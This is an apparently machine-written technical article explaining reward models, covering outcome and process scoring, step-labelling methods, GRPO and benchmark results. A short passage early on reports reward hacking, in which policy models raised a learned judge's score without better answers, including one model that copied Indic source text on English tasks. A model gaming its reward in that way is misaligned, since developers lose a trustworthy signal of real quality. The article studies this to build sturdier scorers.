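# How reward models differ: scoring steps or whole answers, reading images, reasoning before scoring, and training by reinforcement learning

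## What a reward model is and the four choices in its design

A reward model is a trained model that scores the output of another AI model. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, or to train the other model to produce outputs that score well. The model being scored is called the policy model, after the term in reinforcement learning for the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. For a language model, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the probability it assigns to each possible next token, given the text so far.

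On problems in mathematics, code or science, policy models usually write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning in plain text, before the final answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats such a response as a sequence of steps $\tau = (\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n)$. A reward model is then a function $R_\theta(p, \tau)$, with trainable weights $\theta$, that takes the problem $p$ and the response $\tau$ and returns a number. If the problem contains a diagram or a photograph, the reward model may have to be a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input.

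Under this definition, the number can measure how likely the final answer is to be correct, how much people would like the response, or whether the response is safe.

### Why anyone trains a scorer

Some tasks do not need a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes training on mathematics problems with known answers. The policy model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a short program could compare it with the reference answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against test cases. A hand-written checker like this is not a reward model because it is not trained.

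Liu and colleagues point out, however, that checkers need a reference answer or an exact specification, and that many give only a pass or a fail at the end of a long solution. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that checkers cannot handle the vast majority of real-world tasks. For example, no program can verify that an essay is good. Even where reference answers exist, a trained scorer may do better. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) compared the two on science and mathematics tasks over 450 steps of reinforcement learning, and model-based verifiers outperformed a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average.

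DeepSeek therefore trained two reward models for general queries, one for helpfulness and one for safety. For the helpfulness data, an earlier DeepSeek model compared each pair of responses four times, in random order. The developers averaged the four judgments and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. For the safety data, they used 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

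They kept both models away from mathematics and code because of reward hacking, in which a policy model raises the reward model's score without producing better answers. They had seen this happen in large-scale training, and even for general queries they used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a later case, from training against a learned judge for Indian languages. On tasks that called for output in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often copied the Indic source text. Given this risk, it makes sense to use a trained scorer mainly where no checker will do.

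### Three uses

The simplest use of a reward model is Best-of-N, which doesn't change any model's weights. The policy model samples N answers to the same problem, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring answer. The usual alternative is a majority vote over final answers, which needs no scorer but fails whenever the policy model's most common answer is wrong. If five samples out of eight agree on the same mistake, the vote returns the mistake, while a good reward model can still pick a correct answer if there is one among the other three. A bad reward model can do worse than the vote, and increasing N does not fix this, since more samples also mean more chances for a poor answer to get a high score by accident.

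Developers also use reward models to filter training data. They sample many solutions, discard those with low scores, and use the rest for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs. High scores do not guarantee good training data. Liu and colleagues cite work in which solutions polished by a stronger model scored higher but could be less useful for training a small model than solutions closer to the small model's own style.

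The third use is as the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward hacking is most severe in this use because the policy changes in response to the scores. For example, if the reward model overrates long answers, repeated updates push the policy towards longer answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by the same three uses.

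### Two ways to fit the scores

How a reward model learns depends on the data. If the data are comparisons, the standard choice is the Bradley–Terry loss. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives it from a model of paired comparisons in which the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one,

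$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \sigma(r_c - r_r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, the preference probability is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 \approx 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training adjusts the model much more for pairs it ranks wrongly.

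Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same loss. A Bradley–Terry score therefore has no natural zero. It can rank answers to one problem, but there is no value above which an answer counts as correct.

If the data are single answers with a label, $y = 1$ for correct and $y = 0$ for incorrect, the reward model outputs a probability $r$ between 0 and 1 and the loss is the binary cross-entropy:

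$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\left[\, y \log r + (1 - y) \log (1 - r) \,\right].$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each label. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is incorrect. Training doesn't require a second answer to the same problem, and each score can be interpreted on its own. The formula works for one label on a complete answer or for a label on every step, in which case the step losses are added together. A step label is the training target that marks whether a step is good, and it comes from people, another model, or rollouts. A rollout is one sampled completion, and many rollouts from the same step give an estimate of how often that step leads to a correct answer.

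Step labels are also used to test reward models, but accuracy is misleading when most steps are correct. If 90 of 100 steps are correct, a reward model that approves every step is 90% accurate even though it catches no errors. Researchers therefore often report macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps so that both classes count equally. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of steps the model puts in the class that belong there) and recall (the share of steps belonging to the class that the model finds). The model that approves every step has an F1 score of 0.95 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47.

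### From scores to updates: GRPO

Reinforcement learning needs a rule that turns scores into changes of weights. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a separate value model to predict how much reward to expect, and credits an answer for beating the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model and compares each sampled output with the average of its group. For one prompt the model samples $G$ outputs, which receive rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. The advantage of output $i$ is

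$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. To keep the model from changing too much, training clips how much any one update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and penalizes the model for diverging from a reference copy.

Take a group of four outputs with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each of the three good outputs gets $0.25 / 0.433 \approx +0.58$, and the bad one gets $-0.75 / 0.433 \approx -1.73$. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less gives +0.5 and −1.5, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

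If all four rewards are 1, or all four are 0, each reward equals the mean, so every numerator and every advantage is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero. Apart from the drift penalty, nothing changes the weights, and the computation that went into the four outputs is wasted. Such groups are common. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), on training a model to rate the quality of images, counted 3,282 of them out of 20,832, or 15.75%. *DAPO* (2025) proposes discarding every prompt on which the model is always right or always wrong, and continuing to sample. *MR-IQA-2* got slightly better results with this method, but it took 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more time per pass through the data, and the final version went back to plain GRPO.

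According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dividing by the standard deviation creates a bias towards questions with little variation in correctness. In a group of sixteen outputs, a single correct output gets an advantage of 3.87, whereas each correct output gets an advantage of 1 when eight are correct.

### The four choices

Reward models differ in many details, but most can be classified by four yes/no properties. *VRPRM* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four to compare its model with earlier ones.

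| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Does it score each step of the answer? | outcome reward model: one score for the complete answer | process reward model: a score for each step |
| Can it take images? | text only | vision-language reward model |
| Does it reason in writing before it scores? | scalar reward model | reasoning reward model |
| Did reinforcement learning improve its own judgments? | supervised training only, or no special training | RL-trained reward model |

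Papers use these terms inconsistently. Lambert reserves "outcome reward model" for a model that predicts correctness from labelled outcomes, often at every token, and treats Bradley–Terry models separately. Liu and colleagues use the name for anything that scores a complete response, which is more useful for comparing designs. Papers also often call scalar reward models "discriminative" and reasoning ones "generative", but these categories differ slightly. A language model that outputs only "Yes" or "No" is technically generating text, but it belongs with the scalar models because it doesn't write out any reasoning.

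DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model from 2025 gives one score to a whole response rather than scoring each step. An added output layer produces the score, without written reasoning. The model was trained in one supervised pass over the preference pairs rather than by reinforcement learning.

### Two confusions

"Steps" and "reinforcement learning" each have two meanings in this field, which an invented example helps to distinguish. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pens and 3 loose pens, then hands out 18. How many pens are left? The policy model answers in three steps: 7 × 12 = 84; 84 + 3 = 87; 87 − 18 = 71. The last step is wrong because 87 − 18 = 69.

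A scalar process reward model might return 0.97, 0.95 and 0.08 for these steps without writing any text. A reasoning outcome reward model might write a paragraph that works through all three lines, notes that 87 − 18 is 69, and ends with "incorrect". Although that paragraph goes step by step, the model gives only one score, so it is not a process reward model. The steps in the table's first question belong to the answer being judged, which is the reward model's input, while the reasoning in the third question is text that the reward model produces. A reward model can score steps without writing reasoning, write reasoning without scoring steps, or do both.

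As for reinforcement learning, suppose a developer wants to improve the reasoning reward model. The pen answer stays fixed, and its label, "incorrect", is known. The reward model samples four judgments, three of which say "incorrect" and one "correct". Matching the label earns 1 and missing it earns 0, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73, and the update changes the reward model's weights. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains a verifier in essentially this way, with +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for one that does not. (The advantages come out the same, because GRPO removes the scale.)

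To improve the policy model instead, the developer keeps the reward model fixed. The policy model samples four answers to the pen problem, the reward model scores them, and training uses those scores as rewards to update the policy model's weights. Only the first procedure produces an RL-trained reward model. DeepSeek's helpfulness model provided rewards for reinforcement learning but was not itself trained that way.

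Some recent systems do both. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes its recipe as "RL with (RL-trained) language models as reward models". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a single network both to answer hard-to-verify prompts and to judge such answers in writing, and improves it at both tasks with reinforcement learning. Each update can still be classified by whether the network was producing an answer or a judgment, and only updates on its judgments count towards the fourth question.

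## Scoring whole answers and scoring steps

The first of the four choices is whether a reward model scores each step or only the whole answer. For a problem $p$ and an answer with steps $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_n$, a process reward model usually scores each step from the problem and the steps written so far:

$$\text{outcome: } r = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:n}), \qquad \text{process: } r_t = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:t}) \;\text{ for } t = 1, \ldots, n.$$

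The difference matters most when an answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. In the pen problem (7 boxes of 12 pens, 3 loose pens, 18 handed out), the policy model might write 7 × 12 = 82; 82 + 3 = 87; 87 − 18 = 69. The second mistake cancels the first, so the final answer, 69, is correct. A program that checks final answers labels this solution 1, so an outcome reward model that gives it 0.9 has a loss of only 0.11. This trains the reward model to give high scores to a solution with two false equations. A person labeling the steps would give the first one a 0, and a process reward model that outputs 0.9 for that step has a loss of 2.30.

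Solutions with correct final answers but wrong steps are common on hard problems. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked a sample of solutions from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, all with correct final answers. A substantial share contained wrong steps, and the share was larger for olympiad problems than for grade-school ones.

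### From outcome labels to PRM800K

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an early outcome reward model for mathematics at OpenAI. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps. For each training problem they sampled 100 solutions, labeled each one by its final answer alone, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time they sampled 100 new solutions and chose the one the verifier scored highest, which raised accuracy about as much as making the policy model 30 times larger. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy began to fall when the verifier chose among more than 400 samples.

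This verifier already scored each answer many times, once after every token, although every token in a solution had the same label. A version that scored only at the end learned faster at first but did worse in the long run. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that scoring throughout pushes the model to judge the reasoning rather than memorize final answers.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators marked the first "major mistake" in each solution, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. This gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to GSM8K problems. When each reward model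 helped choose among 96 samples, the final answer was wrong 14.8% of the time with the outcome model and 14.1% with the process model.

The outcome model's predictions also matched the human step labels more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K. In short arithmetic problems, a wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong, so spotting wrong steps may be the easiest way to predict the outcome. The two models were also related, because the team had few human labels and so started the process model from the outcome model's weights.

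Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used far more human labels and harder problems, from the MATH dataset. Their training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A policy model based on GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Labelers marked a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. They marked all other steps negative. They knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

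In the main phase of the project, labelers stopped at the first negative step. For a correct solution, the step labels therefore contain the same information as an outcome label. For a wrong solution, they add only the location of the first mistake. The team preferred to label "convincing" wrong answers, which the current process reward model rated highly, and it retrained that model between rounds. As a result, only 14.2% of the labeled solutions end in a correct answer, although 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, labeling solutions at random required about 2.6 times as much data as choosing them this way.

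Lightman and colleagues then sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The solution with the highest process score was correct for 78.2% of the problems. Their outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead over it grew with the number of samples. The two models had different training sets, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment that used identical solutions for training.

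### What a step label can mean

PRM800K labels steps for correctness, which papers define in different ways. Suppose the pen solution starts with 7 × 12 = 82 and continues with 82 + 3 = 85. The second step adds correctly but uses a wrong number from the first. Uesato and colleagues would label the second step incorrect because the solution already contains a mistake, while Lightman and colleagues would leave it unlabeled. Under the rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers several subjects besides mathematics, a later step can count as good if it corrects an earlier mistake, and a step is bad if checking it takes a lot of effort, even if it is true.

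A label can instead measure the chance of eventual success. If $s$ is the partial solution up to and including step $t$, this is the probability that a given model, continuing from $s$, reaches the correct answer:

$$Q_t = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid p, \tau_{1:t}).$$

Zhang and colleagues insist that $Q_t$ is different from correctness. Correctness is a fact about the step, whereas $Q_t$ is a forecast that also depends on the model that continues from it. A correct step in a very hard problem can have a low $Q_t$, and a wrong step can have a high one if the model tends to notice and fix such mistakes. Outside mathematics, though, developers may have to rely on a forecast. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action by an AI agent is often unclear, so developers have to estimate it from what happens later.

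The third possibility is to score a step by its progress, the change $Q_t - Q_{t-1}$. A step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% gets a high score, and one that lowers it from 60% to 55% gets a negative score, even though its $Q_t$ is higher than the first step's. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for this definition, provided that a separate "prover" policy generates the continuations instead of the policy model being improved.

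One possible prover is the policy model with $n$ attempts instead of one. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this prover in one of its labeling schemes. If one attempt succeeds with probability $Q$, at least one of $n$ succeeds with probability $1 - (1 - Q)^n$. With $n = 4$, a step that raises $Q$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the prover's chance of success from 0.34 to 0.59. A step that raises $Q$ from 0.8 to 0.9 barely changes the prover's chance, which was already 0.998. Most of the credit therefore goes to steps that improve the policy model's chances on problems it usually fails.

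### Labels from rollouts

Human step labels are expensive, so most later projects estimate them from rollouts, a method known as Monte Carlo labeling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one that can still lead to the correct answer. A model called the completer takes the solution up to step $t$ and finishes it $N$ times, and a program compares the final answers with the reference. If $c_t$ of the $N$ rollouts succeed, the step gets either a hard label or a soft label:

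$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } c_t = 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{c_t}{N}.$$

The team used eight rollouts per step and labeled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators. To check the labels, they annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts from a 70-billion-parameter completer, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More rollouts made them less accurate because the completer had more chances to recover from a wrong step. If it recovers 10% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with four rollouts but 81% with sixteen. Soft labels don't have this problem and moved closer to the human labels with more rollouts, but reward models trained on either kind performed about equally well.

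Xiong and colleagues also tried a label based on ratios, which counts a step as good if $\hat{Q}_t / \hat{Q}_{t-1}$, the success rate after the step divided by the rate before it, exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. To see the difference, suppose 10 of 16 rollouts succeed when the completer starts from the bare problem, and 12, 11, 2, 2 and 0 succeed when it starts after steps 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 of a long solution.

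| Start of rollouts | Successes out of 16 | Success rate | "Any success" label | Ratio to previous rate | Ratio label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 10 | 0.63 | | | |
| After step 1 | 12 | 0.75 | good | 1.20 | good |
| After step 2 | 11 | 0.69 | good | 0.92 | good |
| After step 3 | 2 | 0.13 | good | 0.18 | bad |
| After step 4 | 2 | 0.13 | good | 1.00 | good |
| After step 5 | 0 | 0.00 | bad | 0.00 | bad |

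Step 3 is very probably a mistake, since the success rate falls from 69% to 13%. The "any success" rule passes it because two rollouts still reached the correct answer, and puts the first error at step 5. The ratio rule rejects step 3 but passes step 4, which did no further damage, so a good ratio label does not mean the solution so far is sound.

Sixteen rollouts are also a small sample. At a success rate of 0.69, the standard error is about 0.12, so the drop from 12 to 11 could easily be chance, and a threshold of 1 would have rejected step 2 without good evidence. The zero after step 5 is weak evidence too, because if the true rate had stayed at 0.125, all sixteen rollouts would still fail about 12% of the time.

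Running rollouts from every step takes a lot of computation. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduces OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If any rollout succeeds, the search moves to the second half; otherwise, it moves to the first half. In the paper's illustration, the search finds an error at step 7 in three rounds. OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts in a search tree so it can reuse them. But because the search relies on the "any success" test, it would miss step 3 in the example above and stop at step 5.

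### Cutting an answer into steps

The number of rollouts depends on how many steps an answer has, which depends partly on how a step is defined. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy model to write one step per line, while Zhang and colleagues split answers at blank lines. Splitting at blank lines is simple, but Xiong and colleagues found that it often separates a sentence from its equation. A step may then be only the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which can hardly be right or wrong.

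Their alternative is for the policy model to mark where its own steps begin and end. They asked a larger model to divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, such as setting up an equation or doing a calculation, and fine-tuned the policy model on the divided solutions. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of steps fell from 9.9 to 6.8, and accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems stayed at 73.3%. Even so, labeling solutions to 40,000 problems with 16 rollouts per step took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs.

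Long chains of thought make this worse. When Xiong and colleagues cut answers at blank lines, they counted more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each per answer in most open reasoning models. At 16 rollouts per step, a single answer would need at least 2,400 completions. *AdaptiveStep*, a method listed in *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), sets step size by the model's confidence instead of cutting at blank lines.

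### Testing whether a model finds errors

Best-of-N accuracy shows whether a reward model picks right answers, but not whether it finds wrong steps. The usual test for that is ProcessBench (2024), which contains solutions by various language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. For a scalar process reward model, the predicted error is normally the first step whose score falls below a threshold.

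The benchmark's score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One, $a_{\text{err}}$, is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds exactly the first wrong step. The other, $a_{\text{ok}}$, is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts:

$$F = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{ok}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{ok}}}.$$

Papers call this harmonic mean an F1 score, although it is neither the standard F1, as Xiong and colleagues note, nor macro F1. It is low for models that approve everything. One model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data accepted 95.0% of error-free Omni-MATH solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of flawed ones. The ordinary average of these two figures is 49.5, but their harmonic mean is 7.7.

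Another benchmark, PRMBench, also tests for the kind of error a step contains. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, language models inserted errors into the benchmark's solutions, and people verified them.

### What is wrong with rollout labels

Zhang and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, first trained a process reward model on rollout labels in the usual way and were disappointed with it. They then trained 7-billion-parameter models on four sets of step labels to compare the sources of those labels. They tested each model on ProcessBench and measured how well it picked among eight answers.

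| Source of step labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Zhang and colleagues' data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter language model, same data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels were best for finding errors, even though they were the smallest set and covered only MATH problems. The larger set of rollout labels gave the highest Best-of-8 accuracy, but the differences were small, and none of the four models beat a majority vote, which reached 66.2%.

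Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success, so a reward model that correctly gives it a low score can lose points. ProcessBench contains 521 of these solutions. Averaged over the four problem sets, the published Math-Shepherd reward model found the error in 13.9% of them, compared with 38.2% for the model trained on PRM800K.

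Rollout labels can mark a wrong step as correct, because the completer may still reach the right answer, as after step 3 in the worked example. They can also mark a correct step as wrong, because the completer may fail eight times in a row on a hard problem. The second error probably explains why the model trained on the larger set of rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions, compared with 87.3% for the model trained on human labels.

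It may also explain why Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they required more than one success in eight before calling a step correct. A stricter rule excludes more lucky recoveries but also marks more correct steps in hard problems as wrong. A ratio label partly avoids this trade-off because the problem's difficulty affects the success rates both before and after the step. The evidence for this approach is mixed. In Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter experiments, ratio labels gave a lower ProcessBench score than "any success" labels for a scalar model with supervised training (35.7 against 38.9), but a higher one for a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning (60.5 against 53.8).

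Zhang and colleagues' own remedy was to keep a solution only if the rollouts and a language model acting as judge agreed on where the first error was. This removed about 60% of the data, but a reward model trained on the rest was about as good at finding errors as one trained on the full set labeled by the judge. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. The final models scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion.

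Wang and colleagues had reported that their rollout labels beat PRM800K for choosing final answers on MATH, but they did not measure how well the labels worked for locating errors. They also pointed out that their dataset was four times larger and that PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they were scoring. Their result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues', and together the two suggest that rollout labels are better suited to choosing answers than to locating errors in them.

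### Labels without reference answers

Rollouts still need a reference answer to compare with. Formal verification tools can replace it where developers can translate steps into a formal language: Zheng and colleagues describe FOVER, which gets its step labels from the theorem-proving programs Z3 and Isabelle. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without either. They start from an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and use the probabilities it assigns to a "+" or "−" written after each step. If $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are these probabilities, the score for a first error at step $j$ is

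$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

The probability that a solution has no error is the product of the "+" probabilities of all its steps. Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 to the three steps of a solution. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.11. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.16, so the best guess is that the first error is at step 2.

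The method scores many solutions together in one long text, so that the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. This created a new problem, because a batch in which every solution had the same error position could get a very high score regardless of where the errors were. The authors added a correction for it. They then trained a process reward model by reinforcement learning to find error positions with high joint scores. (It outputs scores without written reasoning, so it is an RL-trained scalar model.)

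On ProcessBench this model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on the four problem sets. Its average, about 48, is well below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' smaller model. The same language model judging each solution separately scored between 26.6 and 49.8. In a Best-of-8 test the unsupervised model reached 60.1%, and a supervised model with the same design and human labels reached 60.0%. All ten reward models in that test scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so it is not very informative. Still, the result is useful for subjects without reference answers, provided that the starting model can already judge the steps to some extent.

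### From step scores to one score

To choose between complete answers, developers have to reduce a process reward model's $n$ step scores to one. Common options are the minimum, the mean, the product and the last score, which can rank the same answers differently. Suppose answer A has three steps with scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, and answer B has ten steps that all score 0.9. The minimum and the mean favor B, the product favors A (0.405 to 0.349), and the last score gives a tie.

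| | Minimum | Mean | Product | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| Answer B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

The minimum and the mean rank B higher, the product ranks A higher despite its doubtful step, and the last score gives a tie. The product penalizes long answers, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge. They chose it because it equals the probability that the whole solution is correct, if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. In their Best-of-1860 test, the product reached 78.2% and the minimum, which Wang and colleagues use, reached 77.6%. With the mean, many good steps in a long answer can outweigh one fatal mistake.

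The best way to combine step scores depends on what the step labels mean. If a score estimates the chance of eventual success, it already includes the risk of later mistakes, and multiplying such scores counts the same risk repeatedly. The last score is then the natural summary because it reflects the whole solution. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on rollout labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for models trained on labels from people or a language model. The unsupervised model is a small exception, because its training target is correctness, yet Gadetsky and colleagues found the last score marginally better than the product.

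A process reward model works as an outcome reward model in practice if the last step's score alone determines the score of the whole response. This can happen even when the response's score is the minimum of its step scores. Four of the open models that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd's, gave the lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses.

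### Designs between the two kinds

An outcome reward model can also score partial answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter outcome model the beginnings of solutions, it scored 38.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd's much smaller process model.

Implicit process reward models make this systematic. They train only on outcome labels, but represent the score of an answer in a form that splits into steps. Gadetsky and colleagues credit the idea to Yuan, Cui and their coauthors. The score is the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities of the answer, one from the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, and one from a fixed reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, times a constant $\beta$:

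$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid p)} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid p, \tau_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_t \mid p, \tau_{1:t-1})}.$$

The sum appears because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for the parts. Training fits the total to the outcome label, and each term then scores one step. The running total up to step $t$ serves as $Q_t$, so a single term measures progress rather than correctness.

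This avoids the work of labeling steps, but the models are not good at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two implicit EurusPRM models, which scored about 31 on ProcessBench and accepted only about a fifth of the error-free OlympiadBench solutions. Their Best-of-8 accuracies, 61.6% and 62.0%, were also the lowest in the comparison. That test multiplied the step scores, which may have put these models at a disadvantage because their scores are not probabilities of correctness. Two other implicit models did as well as the rest in Gadetsky and colleagues' Best-of-8 test.

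Other designs, sometimes called two-headed, produce separate scores of different kinds. Zheng and colleagues describe BiRM as estimating both whether the steps so far are correct and how likely the solution is to succeed. It can therefore rate a step as correct while giving the solution a low chance of success. ReasonFlux-PRM (2025) combines rewards for single steps with a reward for the whole reasoning trace. *BioPRM* (2026) similarly judges each step of a biology laboratory protocol, predicts the type of error, and separately judges the whole protocol.

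## Choosing among candidate answers: when step scores help

Most comparisons of process and outcome reward models use mathematics problems, and the two models often also differ in their base model or training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) removed most of these differences in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained scalar and reasoning versions of both process and outcome models, all from the same base model. They used each of the four to choose among 16 answers, first in mathematics and then in 14 subjects. In mathematics, the scalar process model beat the scalar outcome model. Across the 14 subjects, those two tied and the reasoning outcome model performed best.

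### The four models

The scalar process model gives each answer the score of its lowest-scoring step. The reasoning outcome model ends its analysis with "Yes" or "No". The reasoning process model marks each step as correct or incorrect, stops at the first incorrect one, and then gives "Yes" or "No". For both reasoning models, the score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", averaged over 10 or 16 sampled analyses.

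For mathematics, the models were trained on the human step labels in PRM800K. For the outcome models, a solution was labeled 1 only if every step was correct. This labeling probably helped the outcome models, since Lightman and colleagues had found that outcome labels from a large process reward model worked noticeably better than final-answer checks.

The questions for the 14 subjects, which include law, health, history and engineering, came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. The training set has 5,750 questions and about 84,000 answers. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model generated all the answers. The outcome labels came from the answer key. The step labels came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, as in *VersaPRM*.

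The reasoning models also needed example analyses to imitate. Another language model, QwQ-32B, wrote four analyses of each answer, and the team kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels.

### Results in mathematics and elsewhere

On GSM8K and MATH, the scalar process model chose better answers than the scalar outcome model. With the smallest base model (1.5 billion parameters), the scalar outcome model did worse than a majority vote. Both reasoning models beat both scalar ones, and the reasoning outcome model did slightly better than the reasoning process model.

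The results on MMLU-Pro were different. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct, with 16 candidates and reward models built on a 14-billion-parameter base.

| Policy model | Majority vote | Scalar outcome | Scalar process | Reasoning outcome | Reasoning process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
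| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| gemma-2-9b | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 |

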